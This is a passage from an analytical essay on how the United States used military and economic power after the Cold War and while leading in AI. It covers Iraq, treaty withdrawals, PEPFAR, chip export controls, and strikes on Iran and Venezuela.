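Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft found a statistically significant rise in interventions after 1990, even when they controlled for earlier interventions and the main causes that theorists have proposed. They conclude that unipolarity may push the leading state into more disputes, though it does not necessarily increase disputes worldwide. This is better evidence than a raw count, but the shift to unipolarity happened only once in 75 years. Any other lasting change that began around 1990 would affect the estimate in much the same way, and no time-series method can fully separate its effect from that of unipolarity.

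### War years and war deaths

Monteiro counts only wars between states. By that count, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011 (59%), in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He compares this with 16% for the great powers during the Cold War and 18% from 1816 to 1945. He does not treat the figures as a test of his theory.

His Cold War figure averages the United States with the Soviet Union, which fought few interstate wars of its own. The United States fought in Korea (1950–53) and Vietnam (1965–73) for a total of 13 of the 44 years from 1946 to 1989, or 30%. Its share of years at war therefore roughly doubled, which happens to match the rise in the intervention count.

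Wohlforth (2012) objected that Monteiro's measure was "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He has a point, since those two wars account for 11 of the 13 years at war. Without them, the United States would have been at war for two years in 22, well below its Cold War rate. But a forecaster cannot dismiss them as accidents, because they were the two largest uses of American power in the period and the United States chose to fight the Iraq war.

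Counts of years and cases also don't show scale. Vietnam counts as one war, but over 540,000 American troops were there at its peak in 1969. The table therefore lists deaths beside the count. The figures for American deaths are official and include accidents, while the total death figures are rough and come from several methods.

| War | American military deaths | Estimated deaths on all sides |
|---|---|---|
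| Korea, 1950–53 | 36,600 | 2 to 3 million |
| Vietnam, to 1975 | 58,200 | 1 to over 3 million |
| Gulf War, 1990–91 | 380 | Tens of thousands |
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 2 | About 13,000, mostly Kosovo Albanians |
| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | 2,460 | About 176,000 |
| Iraq, 2003–11 | 4,490 | About 150,000 to over 500,000 |

The United States went to war more often after the Soviet Union collapsed, but the wars killed far fewer people, partly because of American restraint and partly because its opponents no longer had a major power behind them. North Korea and North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese weapons, and Chinese troops fought in Korea, which let them keep fighting large conventional battles. Iraq had no such help in 2003, and its army collapsed within weeks. A more dominant United States might well continue this pattern, fighting frequent wars that do it little harm.

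### Other explanations for the rise

The timing of American interventions after the Cold War does not fit well with the alternative explanation that more civil wars called for outside help. According to RAND research that the Cato Institute quotes, interventions rose quickly "just as [rates of global] conflict began to subside". Civil wars are also too common to explain which ones Washington entered. Barry Posen's *Civil Wars & the Structure of World Power* gives an average of 2.2 new ones a year over seven decades. The United States stayed out of most of them, including Rwanda in 1994, when a genocide killed at least half a million people. *Integrated Realism and Hegemonic Military Intervention in Unipolarity* (2003) notes that it also held back in post-Soviet crises, where Russia was close by.

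Some of the new interventions had humanitarian aims. S-USIH (2023), a review of a military history of the period, connects the operations in Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo with such aims. Kushi and Toft accept that humanitarian reasons played some part, but cite research that these missions usually failed to achieve humanitarian goals. They also argue that if the United States intervened mainly for its own security, it should have intervened less once no peer threatened it. Monteiro's theory offers one explanation for why it did not, which is that a weak state without a protector is easier to attack.

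The attacks of September 11, 2001 cannot explain the higher rate of intervention, because interventions had become more frequent a decade earlier. The project counts 114 cases since 1989 and 72 since 2000, which leaves 42 for the 1990s, or 4.2 a year. From 2000 to 2019 the rate was 3.6 a year. The attacks mainly made interventions larger and longer. They led directly to the war in Afghanistan and made the Iraq war politically possible, and GZERO Media's *America’s long arm of counterterrorism* (2026) reports American counterterrorism operations in dozens of countries since the attacks.

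Technology made force less risky for the side that had it. Guided weapons made up about 8% of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used against Iraq in 1991 and about two thirds in 2003. *Grand strategy* (2025), published by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues that success in the Gulf War and Kosovo convinced American leaders that they could win from the air with few casualties. In 1993 Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the United Nations, asked General Colin Powell what the point was of having such a superb military if they could not use it. Later, armed drones removed the risk to pilots. President Obama approved more than 500 strikes, mostly by drone, in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, where the United States was not openly at war.

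The explanation that new weapons made force easier to use is the least reassuring about AI. If the loss of a rival caused the rise in interventions, a strong China might reverse it, a possibility Toft and Kushi (2023) consider in *The Roots of Washington’s Addiction to Military Force*. If guided weapons and drones caused it, better AI would probably add to it even with a rival present. The two causes arrived together, so the data, which end in 2019, cannot separate them. Since then American forces have captured Venezuela's president and attacked Iran (The Week, *A running list of the countries where Trump has authorized military action*), and Turse (2026), in *Trump’s Secret Wars on the World Keep Expanding*, counts more than 20 interventions, conflicts and wars under President Trump.

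### The Gulf War

The United States fought Iraq twice in this period and behaved very differently each time. In August 1990 Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, invaded and annexed Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush went to the UN Security Council, which in November authorised "all necessary means" to remove Iraqi forces if they had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, including the Soviet Union, and China abstained. Congress also approved the war, but the Senate did so by only 52 votes to 47.

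More than thirty countries joined the coalition against Iraq, and allies paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost. The coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait in six weeks of fighting and stopped there, though the road to Baghdad was open. The UN mandate covered only Kuwait, Arab members would probably have left the coalition, and Washington wanted an Iraq strong enough to balance Iran, as Defense Priorities notes.

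The American defense of Kuwait is good evidence of restraint by a very powerful state. The United States defended a weak country with which it had no alliance, under international authority and for a limited aim. But Kuwait's oil, and the danger to Saudi Arabia's, gave it a strong interest in the war. The Soviet Union also still existed, though it was in no condition to resist. And the United States was less restrained toward small states that disagreed with it. After Yemen voted against the resolution, an American diplomat told its ambassador that this was the most expensive vote he would ever cast, and the United States cut its aid.

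### The road to war in 2003

After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. UN inspectors destroyed a great deal before they left in 1998. That year Congress made removing Saddam Hussein's government official American policy, but President Clinton did not invade.

After September 11, President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 offered a new justification for war. It argued that the United States should act against dangerous governments before their threats had fully formed, which Bush called preemption. Lawyers and strategists usually reserve that word for a strike against an enemy who is about to attack, which many think self-defence allows. A war against a country that might become dangerous later is preventive, and the UN Charter gives no right to wage one. Truman's government had publicly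 rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union, but half a century later Bush adopted it against Iraq, which could not retaliate in the same way.

In October 2002 the intelligence agencies gave Congress an estimate, written in about three weeks, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Some of the evidence was very weak. The agencies thought that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, though experts at the Energy Department considered them better suited to rockets. The claim about mobile biological laboratories came largely from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not interviewed. Documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council before the invasion.

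A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no sign that political pressure had changed those judgements, but it had no mandate to examine how officials used them. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney had gone beyond the intelligence when they suggested that Iraq was a partner of al-Qaeda, the group behind the September 11 attacks. According to a British memo from July 2002, the head of British foreign intelligence reported after talks in Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The simplest reading is that officials believed Iraq had some weapons, had decided on war for several reasons, and did not look hard at evidence that might have stopped them.

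In November 2002 the Security Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final chance to disarm. The American ambassador told the other members that the resolution contained no hidden trigger for war but did not stop any country from defending itself. Inspectors returned and carried out over 700 inspections by mid-March without finding any stockpile. Their head, Hans Blix, said they needed more months to finish.

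The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a second resolution. France threatened a veto, and Russia, China and Germany also opposed it. Six smaller members held the deciding votes. One of them, Chile, was waiting for Washington to sign a trade agreement, but it still withheld its support, as did Mexico. The American National Security Agency had asked its British counterpart to help it spy on the undecided delegations, and a British translator leaked the request. The sponsors gave up on 17 March without holding a vote. The invasion began three days later, with troops mainly from the United States and Britain. Both governments claimed that resolutions from the Gulf War gave them authority, a claim that most international lawyers rejected.

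American and other inspectors spent well over a year searching Iraq after the invasion. They concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, though soldiers found old, decayed chemical shells. Saddam had been vague about whether he still had such weapons, partly because he wanted Iran to fear him.

Saddam Hussein's bluff helps answer a theoretical objection to the idea that dominance causes wars. The American Prospect's *How does unipolarity effect the likelihood of war?* points out that under rational theories of bargaining, a stronger hegemon should not fight more, because weaker states will concede more. The theory assumes that both sides know the same things, but in 2003 they did not. Iraq's eventual concessions on inspections also failed to persuade an American government that had already made up its mind. Kenworthy notes in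 *US military intervention abroad* that Bush first justified the Iraq war as preemptive self-defence and only later as a way to install democracy.

 The change mattered once the weapons failed to appear, because it gave the occupation a purpose that no inspector could disprove.

### What the war cost

The occupation authorities dissolved the Iraqi army in May 2003, which left several hundred thousand trained men without work. An insurgency grew, and by 2006 Sunni and Shia militias were fighting a civil war. Estimates of the death toll differ widely, largely because researchers used different methods.

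| Source | Method | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Press reports, checked against hospital and morgue records | 2003–11 | Over 110,000 civilians |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | Interviews with 9,345 households | To June 2006 | 151,000 violent deaths |
| Burnham and colleagues, in *The Lancet* | Interviews with 1,849 households | To July 2006 | 655,000 excess deaths |
| Hagopian and colleagues, in *PLOS Medicine* | Interviews with about 2,000 households | To mid-2011 | Nearly 500,000 excess deaths |

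Household surveys can catch deaths that press counts miss, and an estimate of excess deaths also includes people who died because hospitals or water supplies failed. But surveys extrapolate from small samples. The *Lancet* survey found that the yearly death rate had risen from 5.5 to 13.3 per thousand people. In a country of about 26 million, an extra 7.8 deaths per thousand each year for 3.3 years comes to roughly 670,000, close to the published figure. An error of one death per thousand in the yearly rate would change the total by about 86,000. The American Association for Public Opinion Research also censured the lead researcher, Gilbert Burnham, for refusing to disclose parts of his method. The larger Family Health Survey is probably more reliable for violent deaths, although some families may have hidden killings from government interviewers.

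Before the Iraq War, the White House budget director suggested it would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. By 2014 Congress had provided about $815 billion. In 2008 Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes put the full cost at $3 trillion by adding veterans' care, interest on the debt and wider economic damage such as higher oil prices. The wider damage is the hardest to measure because oil prices also rose for other reasons.

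### The checks that failed

Nearly every restraint that Ikenberry and others describe was in place when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Democrats controlled the Senate when it voted 77 to 23 to authorise the war, a month before an election. Few senators are thought to have read the full intelligence estimate, which contained the dissents. Major newspapers repeated official claims, and the *New York Times* later admitted that it had not been sceptical enough of them. Voters re-elected Bush in 2004, after the searches had found no stockpiles.

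Foreign governments could refuse to help with the invasion of Iraq, but they could not stop it. Turkey's parliament came closest on 1 March 2003, when it declined to let about 62,000 American troops cross into northern Iraq despite an offer of billions of dollars in aid. The army had to attack only from the south. France and Germany kept the war from gaining UN approval, and as a result the United States paid for most of it. Washington resented these allies' opposition but did not threaten their security.

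The strongest check came later, from Iraqis who fought the occupation and Americans who tired of the losses. Democrats won Congress in 2006, but Bush responded by sending more troops. In 2008 he signed an agreement with Iraq's government to withdraw by the end of 2011. President Obama considered leaving a smaller force, but Iraq's leaders would not give it the legal immunity he wanted, and the troops left on schedule. An empire in the ordinary sense would hardly have accepted that refusal. In 2014 Iraq asked for help against the Islamic State, and American forces returned. When Iraq's parliament voted in 2020 to expel foreign troops, President Trump threatened sanctions and the Americans stayed.

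Defense Priorities explains that a very secure country can easily start wars it does not need to fight, but that its public will not tolerate heavy losses in them for long. This check therefore depends on American casualties. If AI-controlled weapons did most of the fighting, far fewer American families would have a reason to demand an end to a war, however many foreigners it killed.

### Treaties that Washington left or refused

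The clearest change in American conduct after the Soviet collapse may concern missiles rather than Iraq. In 1972 Washington and Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited their defences against long-range missiles. Each side stayed vulnerable, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. George W. Bush wanted defences against states such as North Korea and Iran. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

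George W. Bush broke no law by withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, and a month before the withdrawal took effect he signed a new treaty with Russia that cut both sides' deployed warheads. But the ABM Treaty had been one of the best examples of the United States accepting a rule that bound itself. It joined when the Soviet Union could match its missiles and left when Russia was too poor to respond. Other countries could reasonably conclude that the United States would be most likely to keep an AI treaty while they had something to threaten in return.

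The American rejection of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, had less to do with power. The protocol would have required the United States to cut emissions to 7% below their 1990 level, while setting no limits for China or India. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such agreement before negotiators finished it. Clinton's government signed it anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and Bush abandoned it in 2001. Domestic politics would probably have produced the same result even if the Soviet Union had survived. Still, the harm from American emissions fell partly on poor countries that had no say in the decision.

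Washington went further against the International Criminal Court, which can try people for war crimes when their own countries fail to. Clinton signed its treaty in December 2000 but advised against ratifying it unchanged. In May 2002 Bush told the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join. Congress then authorised the president to use any necessary means to free Americans detained by the court. The same law cut military aid to members of the court unless they promised never to hand over Americans, but it exempted NATO members and other major allies, such as Japan and Australia. In July 2003 the government suspended military aid to about 35 countries.

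The law let allies support the International Criminal Court freely but made weaker states choose between the court and American aid, and the historical record shows a similar division. Washington later relaxed this policy, partly because it was losing influence in Latin America. In 2005 it also allowed the Security Council to refer atrocities in Sudan's Darfur region to the court.

The United States also avoided binding treaties during the Cold War. It took forty years to ratify the Genocide Convention, and it stopped accepting the World Court's general jurisdiction in 1985, during the Nicaragua case. But it joined the ban on chemical weapons in 1997, when no rival was pressing it to. The United States therefore did not simply withdraw from treaties after 1991, and only its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty closely tracks the change in power.

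### Helping a future rival and the world's poor

Realists such as Layne and Mearsheimer would expect a dominant state to keep possible rivals weak. For at least a decade Washington did nearly the opposite with China. It agreed terms for China's entry to the World Trade Organization in 1999, and in 2000 Congress made China's normal access to the American market permanent. When China joined in December 2001, its economy was about an eighth the size of America's, and ten years later it was about half the size. Much of that growth came from China's own reforms, but a hostile United States could have slowed it.

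American firms wanted Chinese customers and cheap production, and China had to cut its own tariffs to join the World Trade Organization. Clinton also argued that trade would make China freer. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that Chinese competition eliminated 2 million to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. American support for China's entry shows that a leading state can accept a rising power's growth if it expects to profit and does not feel threatened. China was still far behind, so the policy is weaker evidence about how Washington treats a rival that has nearly caught up.

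The evidence from aid is mixed. American foreign aid fell by about half as a share of national income between 1990 and 2000, as one would expect if competition with Moscow had been an important motive. But in January 2003 Bush proposed the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), with $15 billion over five years, mainly for Africa. In the same speech, he claimed that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa.

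At the time, few Africans with HIV could get the drugs that had made it a treatable disease in rich countries. The programme paid for drugs, testing and clinics, and by the early 2020s the American government credited it with saving about 25 million lives. That figure comes from models of what would have happened without treatment, and other donors and African governments deserve part of the credit. In a 2012 study, Eran Bendavid and colleagues tested the effect more directly by comparing adult deaths in nine of the countries the programme concentrated on with deaths in 18 other African countries, before and after it began. The odds of dying fell by about 16% more in the first group, which implies around 740,000 fewer deaths between 2004 and 2008. The countries Washington chose may have differed in other ways, but the estimate does not assume that treatment reached everyone the programme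 counted.

PEPFAR is the best evidence against the view that the United States is generous only to allies, or only when competing with a rival. Most of the recipients were poor, non-allied and of little military value, and no competitor was offering them a similar programme. Evangelical Christians and AIDS campaigners pressed for it, and Bush seems to have cared about it personally. Washington attached conditions that reflected American politics, such as an early rule that reserved a third of prevention money for promoting abstinence and fidelity. PEPFAR still probably saved several times as many people as the Iraq war killed.

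President George W. Bush started both the Iraq War and PEPFAR, the American program against HIV/AIDS abroad, in 2003. Because the United States had no rival, a small group of its leaders could do great harm or great good to people who had no vote. Patients who depended on PEPFAR could not make a later government continue it, and the aid cuts of 2025 put their treatment at risk.

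## American conduct since 2022 while leading in AI

Since 2022 the United States has led the world in AI and has used that lead in its dealings with other countries. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in AI processor clusters, while China had 15%. In 2024 American developers produced forty notable models and Chinese developers produced fifteen. The lead is modest so far, because Washington can refuse other countries something they want, but its AI has not taken away anyone's nuclear deterrent.

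Joe Biden was president until January 2025, and Donald Trump has been president since. The United States led in AI under both, so the lead alone cannot explain the differences in their conduct toward other nations.

### How a shared network becomes a means of coercion

Banks and manufacturers worldwide depend on networks that private companies built to save money. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a government can use such a network against others. New members tend to join where many others already are, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. Hubs are hard to replace because even a better system is of little use until many people switch to it together. Most hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States.

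A government with legal authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require domestic laws that let the government give the hub orders. In their account, the United States could do both in finance if its allies agreed. On the internet, it could gather information without their agreement, but it had no legal means of making companies cut other countries off.

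Whoever controls a hub can also interfere in business between two foreigners, which goes further than refusing to trade with someone. In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme and restored sanctions, many of which applied to foreign firms with no presence in the United States. European governments objected because they wanted to keep the agreement and the trade, but most large European firms left Iran. A European bank that earned 100 times as much from business in dollars as from Iranian business, for example, would do better to leave if it saw more than a 1% chance of losing access to dollars.

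That November, SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under American pressure. European and American banks had founded SWIFT in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a single New York bank was developing. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. European governments set up their own channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before it closed.

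Farrell and Newman disagree with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected such imbalances to shrink as more hubs appeared. The imbalances in finance have not shrunk much, although each use of a chokepoint gives other countries another reason to build a way around it. AI chips depend on even fewer companies than international payments do. Almost every advanced chip factory also uses American tools and software, so the US government claims authority over many chips that foreign companies make abroad.

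### From controls on China to rules for everyone

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, computers that contain them and the equipment for making them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Officials argued that the chips would help China's armed forces design weapons and help its police watch its citizens. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had stated the broader aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Layne would expect these controls from a state that wants to stay dominant, and they reverse the policy that brought China into the World Trade Organization (WTO). China complained to the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO should not judge matters of national security.

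A week before Biden left office, his administration proposed to ration the chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes the proposal, known as the diffusion rule. Eighteen allies and partners could buy freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect refusal. Most other countries could expect approval until they reached a national quota, and refusal after that. An approved American company with 100,000 controlled chips would have had to keep at least 50,000 in the United States and at least 75,000 in the United States and those eighteen countries combined, with no more than 7,000 in any one other country.

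Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries. It would therefore have let most of the world use AI but not compete to build the strongest systems, much as Atoms for Peace offered reactors but not bombs. The eighteen countries granted free access included Ireland and Taiwan, which are not formal American allies, but left out nineteen of America's 31 NATO allies, among them Poland.

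The diffusion rule would also have restricted foreign access to the strongest models. It required permission to export a model's weights (the numbers a developer needs to run a copy) if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and largely exempted companies from the favoured countries.

None of this took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, partly because the rule insulted dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. The formal repeal in November 2026 also removed the control on model weights, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That leaves much of the decision about foreign access to AI companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped serving firms under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. Segal warns that companies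 could also cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content regulation.

The repeal came in a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order requires it. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that the threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The government argues in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that remote access would otherwise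 defeat the existing controls on shipments.

Exports of such chips to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because officials thought chips were likely to reach China through them. It exempted American companies operating there if they file reports. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting one other senior official, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

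The chip controls combine Farrell and Newman's chokepoint and panopticon effects. Washington can cut off a data centre's supply of chips, and to keep that supply, the data centre has to find out who owns its customers and share enough of that information with its supplier. The Commerce Department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions. Evasion by a Malaysian data centre could therefore hurt Malaysian exporters that have nothing to do with AI.

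### Access as a bargain

The Trump administration preferred selling American AI to rationing it. In July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan and an order on AI exports. The order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gave "continued technological dominance" as one of its aims. The stack is all the products a customer needs, from chips and data centres to models and security. The White House also wanted fewer countries to depend on AI from America's adversaries. Under the plan, as quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, deals must meet US-approved security requirements.

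Industry groups submitted 78 applications, and the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia in November 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* reported that the companies get help finding foreign buyers and may also get faster export licences and federal financing.

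Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme merely approves deals companies would have made anyway. If they are right, the programme is weak evidence of American generosity. Marshall aid consisted mostly of grants, whereas this programme helps American firms make sales. Buyers may still benefit, especially if the alternative is a worse Chinese system.

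The Gulf monarchies could pay for American AI technology. When Trump visited in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a huge AI campus with American companies and promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. That November the Commerce Department let one Emirati and one Saudi company each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting rules. A year later, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced exports worth tens of billions of dollars. Officials argued that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from China. Critics in both parties feared that the technology would reach China through the Gulf.

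Allies also had to bargain. In August 2025, as part of a deal to limit American tariffs, the European Union said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and align its technology security rules with Washington's. Britain signed a technology agreement covering AI with the United States in September. Washington suspended it in December, reportedly because Britain had not given way on unrelated matters such as food standards and its tax on digital companies.

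The United States needs its partners more as suppliers than as customers. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure minerals, chips and energy for AI, and in August 2026 it began a programme to speed up trade in such goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Membership offered limited protection against American restrictions. Singapore and Israel took part in the first Pax Silica summit, but less than a year later the November rule required licences for Singapore's chip imports and barred Israeli chip designers from one of its two forms of approval.

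Washington can quickly withdraw digital help from a country at war, as it did with Ukraine. In March 2025, to press Kyiv toward negotiations, the Trump administration stopped sharing some intelligence for about a week, and an American company suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images provided through a US government programme.

### Terms for China

China had more to bargain with, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that makers of electronics and weapons need. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by those companies. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths. After Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of that month, both governments suspended their measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) announced that the American suspension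 would last until 9 November 2026.

In January 2026 Washington agreed to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip more powerful than any it had allowed there since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. Sales must not delay American orders, and Nvidia may ship China no more than half the number of H200s it has shipped to American customers. Buyers must screen their own customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Bringing the chips to the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff on them, in line with Trump's earlier demand for a quarter of the revenue.

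The Bureau argued that the limits would protect America's lead. Critics doubted that selling China better chips would do so. Either way, the US government could still refuse the next licence for sales to Chinese buyers.

On 25 September 2026, after another meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. Beijing called it an AI dialogue. Neither side gained access to technology, and either can end the talks. The dialogue is still the closest the United States came in these years to restraint toward a rival, and it began while China was close enough behind in AI to be a serious competitor.

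| Policy | Who gained access | Conditions | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Eighteen partners freely, most others up to a quota | Security standards, and limits on where companies put their chips | Commerce Department |
| Gulf licences, 2025 | One company each in the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting rules | Commerce Department |
| Export programme | Foreign buyers of American systems | Payment, and security standards that Washington approves | Commerce Department and the suppliers |
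| British technology deal | Both countries | Progress on trade, as it turned out | Either government, and Washington suspended it |
| H200 sales, 2026 | Chinese buyers with a licence | A volume cap, civilian use and testing in the United States | Commerce Department |
| Remote computing rule, 2026 | Chinese customers only through licensed data centres, above a threshold | Checks on customers and their owners | Commerce Department |

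### Iran, Venezuela and Cuba

The United States used force much more freely against countries that could not retaliate effectively. On 22 June 2025, nine days after Israel began bombing Iran, American aircraft and missiles struck three Iranian nuclear sites. The United States told the United Nations that it was defending itself and Israel against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched far beyond what power stations need. But the American director of national intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and many international lawyers concluded that no Iranian attack was imminent enough to justify self-defence. By the distinction lawyers drew over Iraq in 2003, the strikes were preventive rather than pre-emptive.

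On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump cited Iran's missiles and nuclear ambitions, and he urged Iranians to take over their government. The United States had last helped overthrow an Iranian government in 1953. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April.

The American campaign against Venezuela began at sea in September 2025, when American forces started destroying boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. The strikes had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. The administration described this as an arrest with military support. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the operation a dangerous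 precedent, since an American indictment does not give the United States the right under international law to invade another country.

Maduro had very probably stolen the 2024 election, and opposition tally sheets showed that he had lost by about two to one. Washington worked with his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, instead of installing the apparent winner. Trump said that the United States would "run" the country for a time and that American companies would rebuild its oil industry. Officials argued that working with the existing government would avoid a collapse like the one that followed the invasion of Iraq. That is a reasonable argument for stability, but the operation replaced a ruler without giving Venezuelans the government they had voted for.

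On 8 January the Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a resolution against further military action in Venezuela. Two Republicans then changed their minds after the administration gave them assurances, and the vice president's tie-breaking vote blocked the resolution.

Cuba had relied on Venezuelan oil, which stopped coming after Maduro's capture. At the end of January Trump threatened tariffs on any country that supplied Cuba, and Mexico halted its shipments. The administration accused Cuba's government of repression and of hosting Russian and Chinese intelligence facilities. Blackouts and fuel shortages spread, and most of the hardship fell on Cubans who had no say in what their government did. This is the chokepoint effect with oil instead of dollars, because Washington could stop Mexico's trade with Cuba by threatening Mexico's much larger trade with the United States.

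American forces have used AI in at least one of these campaigns. According to Segal, Anthropic's Claude model was supporting operations in Iran in early 2026. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, confirmed that his forces used AI tools to sort through large amounts of data, and said that people made the final decisions about targets. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the military had also used Claude in the operation to capture Maduro, but Anthropic would not confirm it. Nobody has shown that either campaign depended on AI, and the United States was able to bomb Iran and seize foreign leaders long before it had such tools.

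At the time of the war in Iran, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Segal thinks it did so to punish Anthropic and intimidate others. Neither of Anthropic's conditions would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to help plan an attack on another country.

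### Tariffs, Greenland and withdrawals

In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, including 20% on the European Union and 24% on Japan. He argued that trade deficits were a national emergency and that other countries had long treated American exporters unfairly. Most economists deny that a deficit with one country is evidence of unfairness. The tariffs also exceeded limits the United States had accepted in the World Trade Organization. Japan got its rate lowered to 15% by promising to invest $550 billion in projects that Trump would choose. The United States would receive 90% of the profits once both sides had recovered their money.

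The United States imposed a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because Brazil's courts were trying former president Jair Bolsonaro, an ally of Trump's, for plotting a coup. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind most of these tariffs did not authorise them. The same day, Trump announced a new tariff under a different law.

Trump also wanted Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, and for a year he refused to rule out taking it by force. He argued that the United States needed it to defend the Arctic against Russia and China. Denmark replied that a 1951 agreement already let the Americans keep bases there, and Greenland's leaders said it was not for sale. In January 2026, after several European countries sent a few soldiers to the island, Trump threatened to impose tariffs on eight of them until they agreed to a sale. Four days later, with share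 prices down and the European Union preparing to retaliate, he dropped the threat and said he would not use force.

The second Trump administration left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and in January 2026 it ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies and agreements, which officials called wasteful or hostile to American interests. One was the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved and nearly every country has joined. The administration also imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court, including judges from Canada and France, both American allies. The 2002 US law against the court had exempted allies.

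The aid cuts probably harmed more people than any of this. By March 2025 the government had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, and it closed the agency that July. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the cancelled programmes had not served American interests, though the administration kept some lifesaving treatment, including much of PEPFAR's. A study in *The Lancet* projected that the cuts could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030. The projection assumes that the cuts last and that nobody else replaces the aid, so the true number may be much lower. A tenth of the projected deaths, 1.4 million, would still exceed most estimates of the deaths in the Iraq war.

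### A break or a continuation

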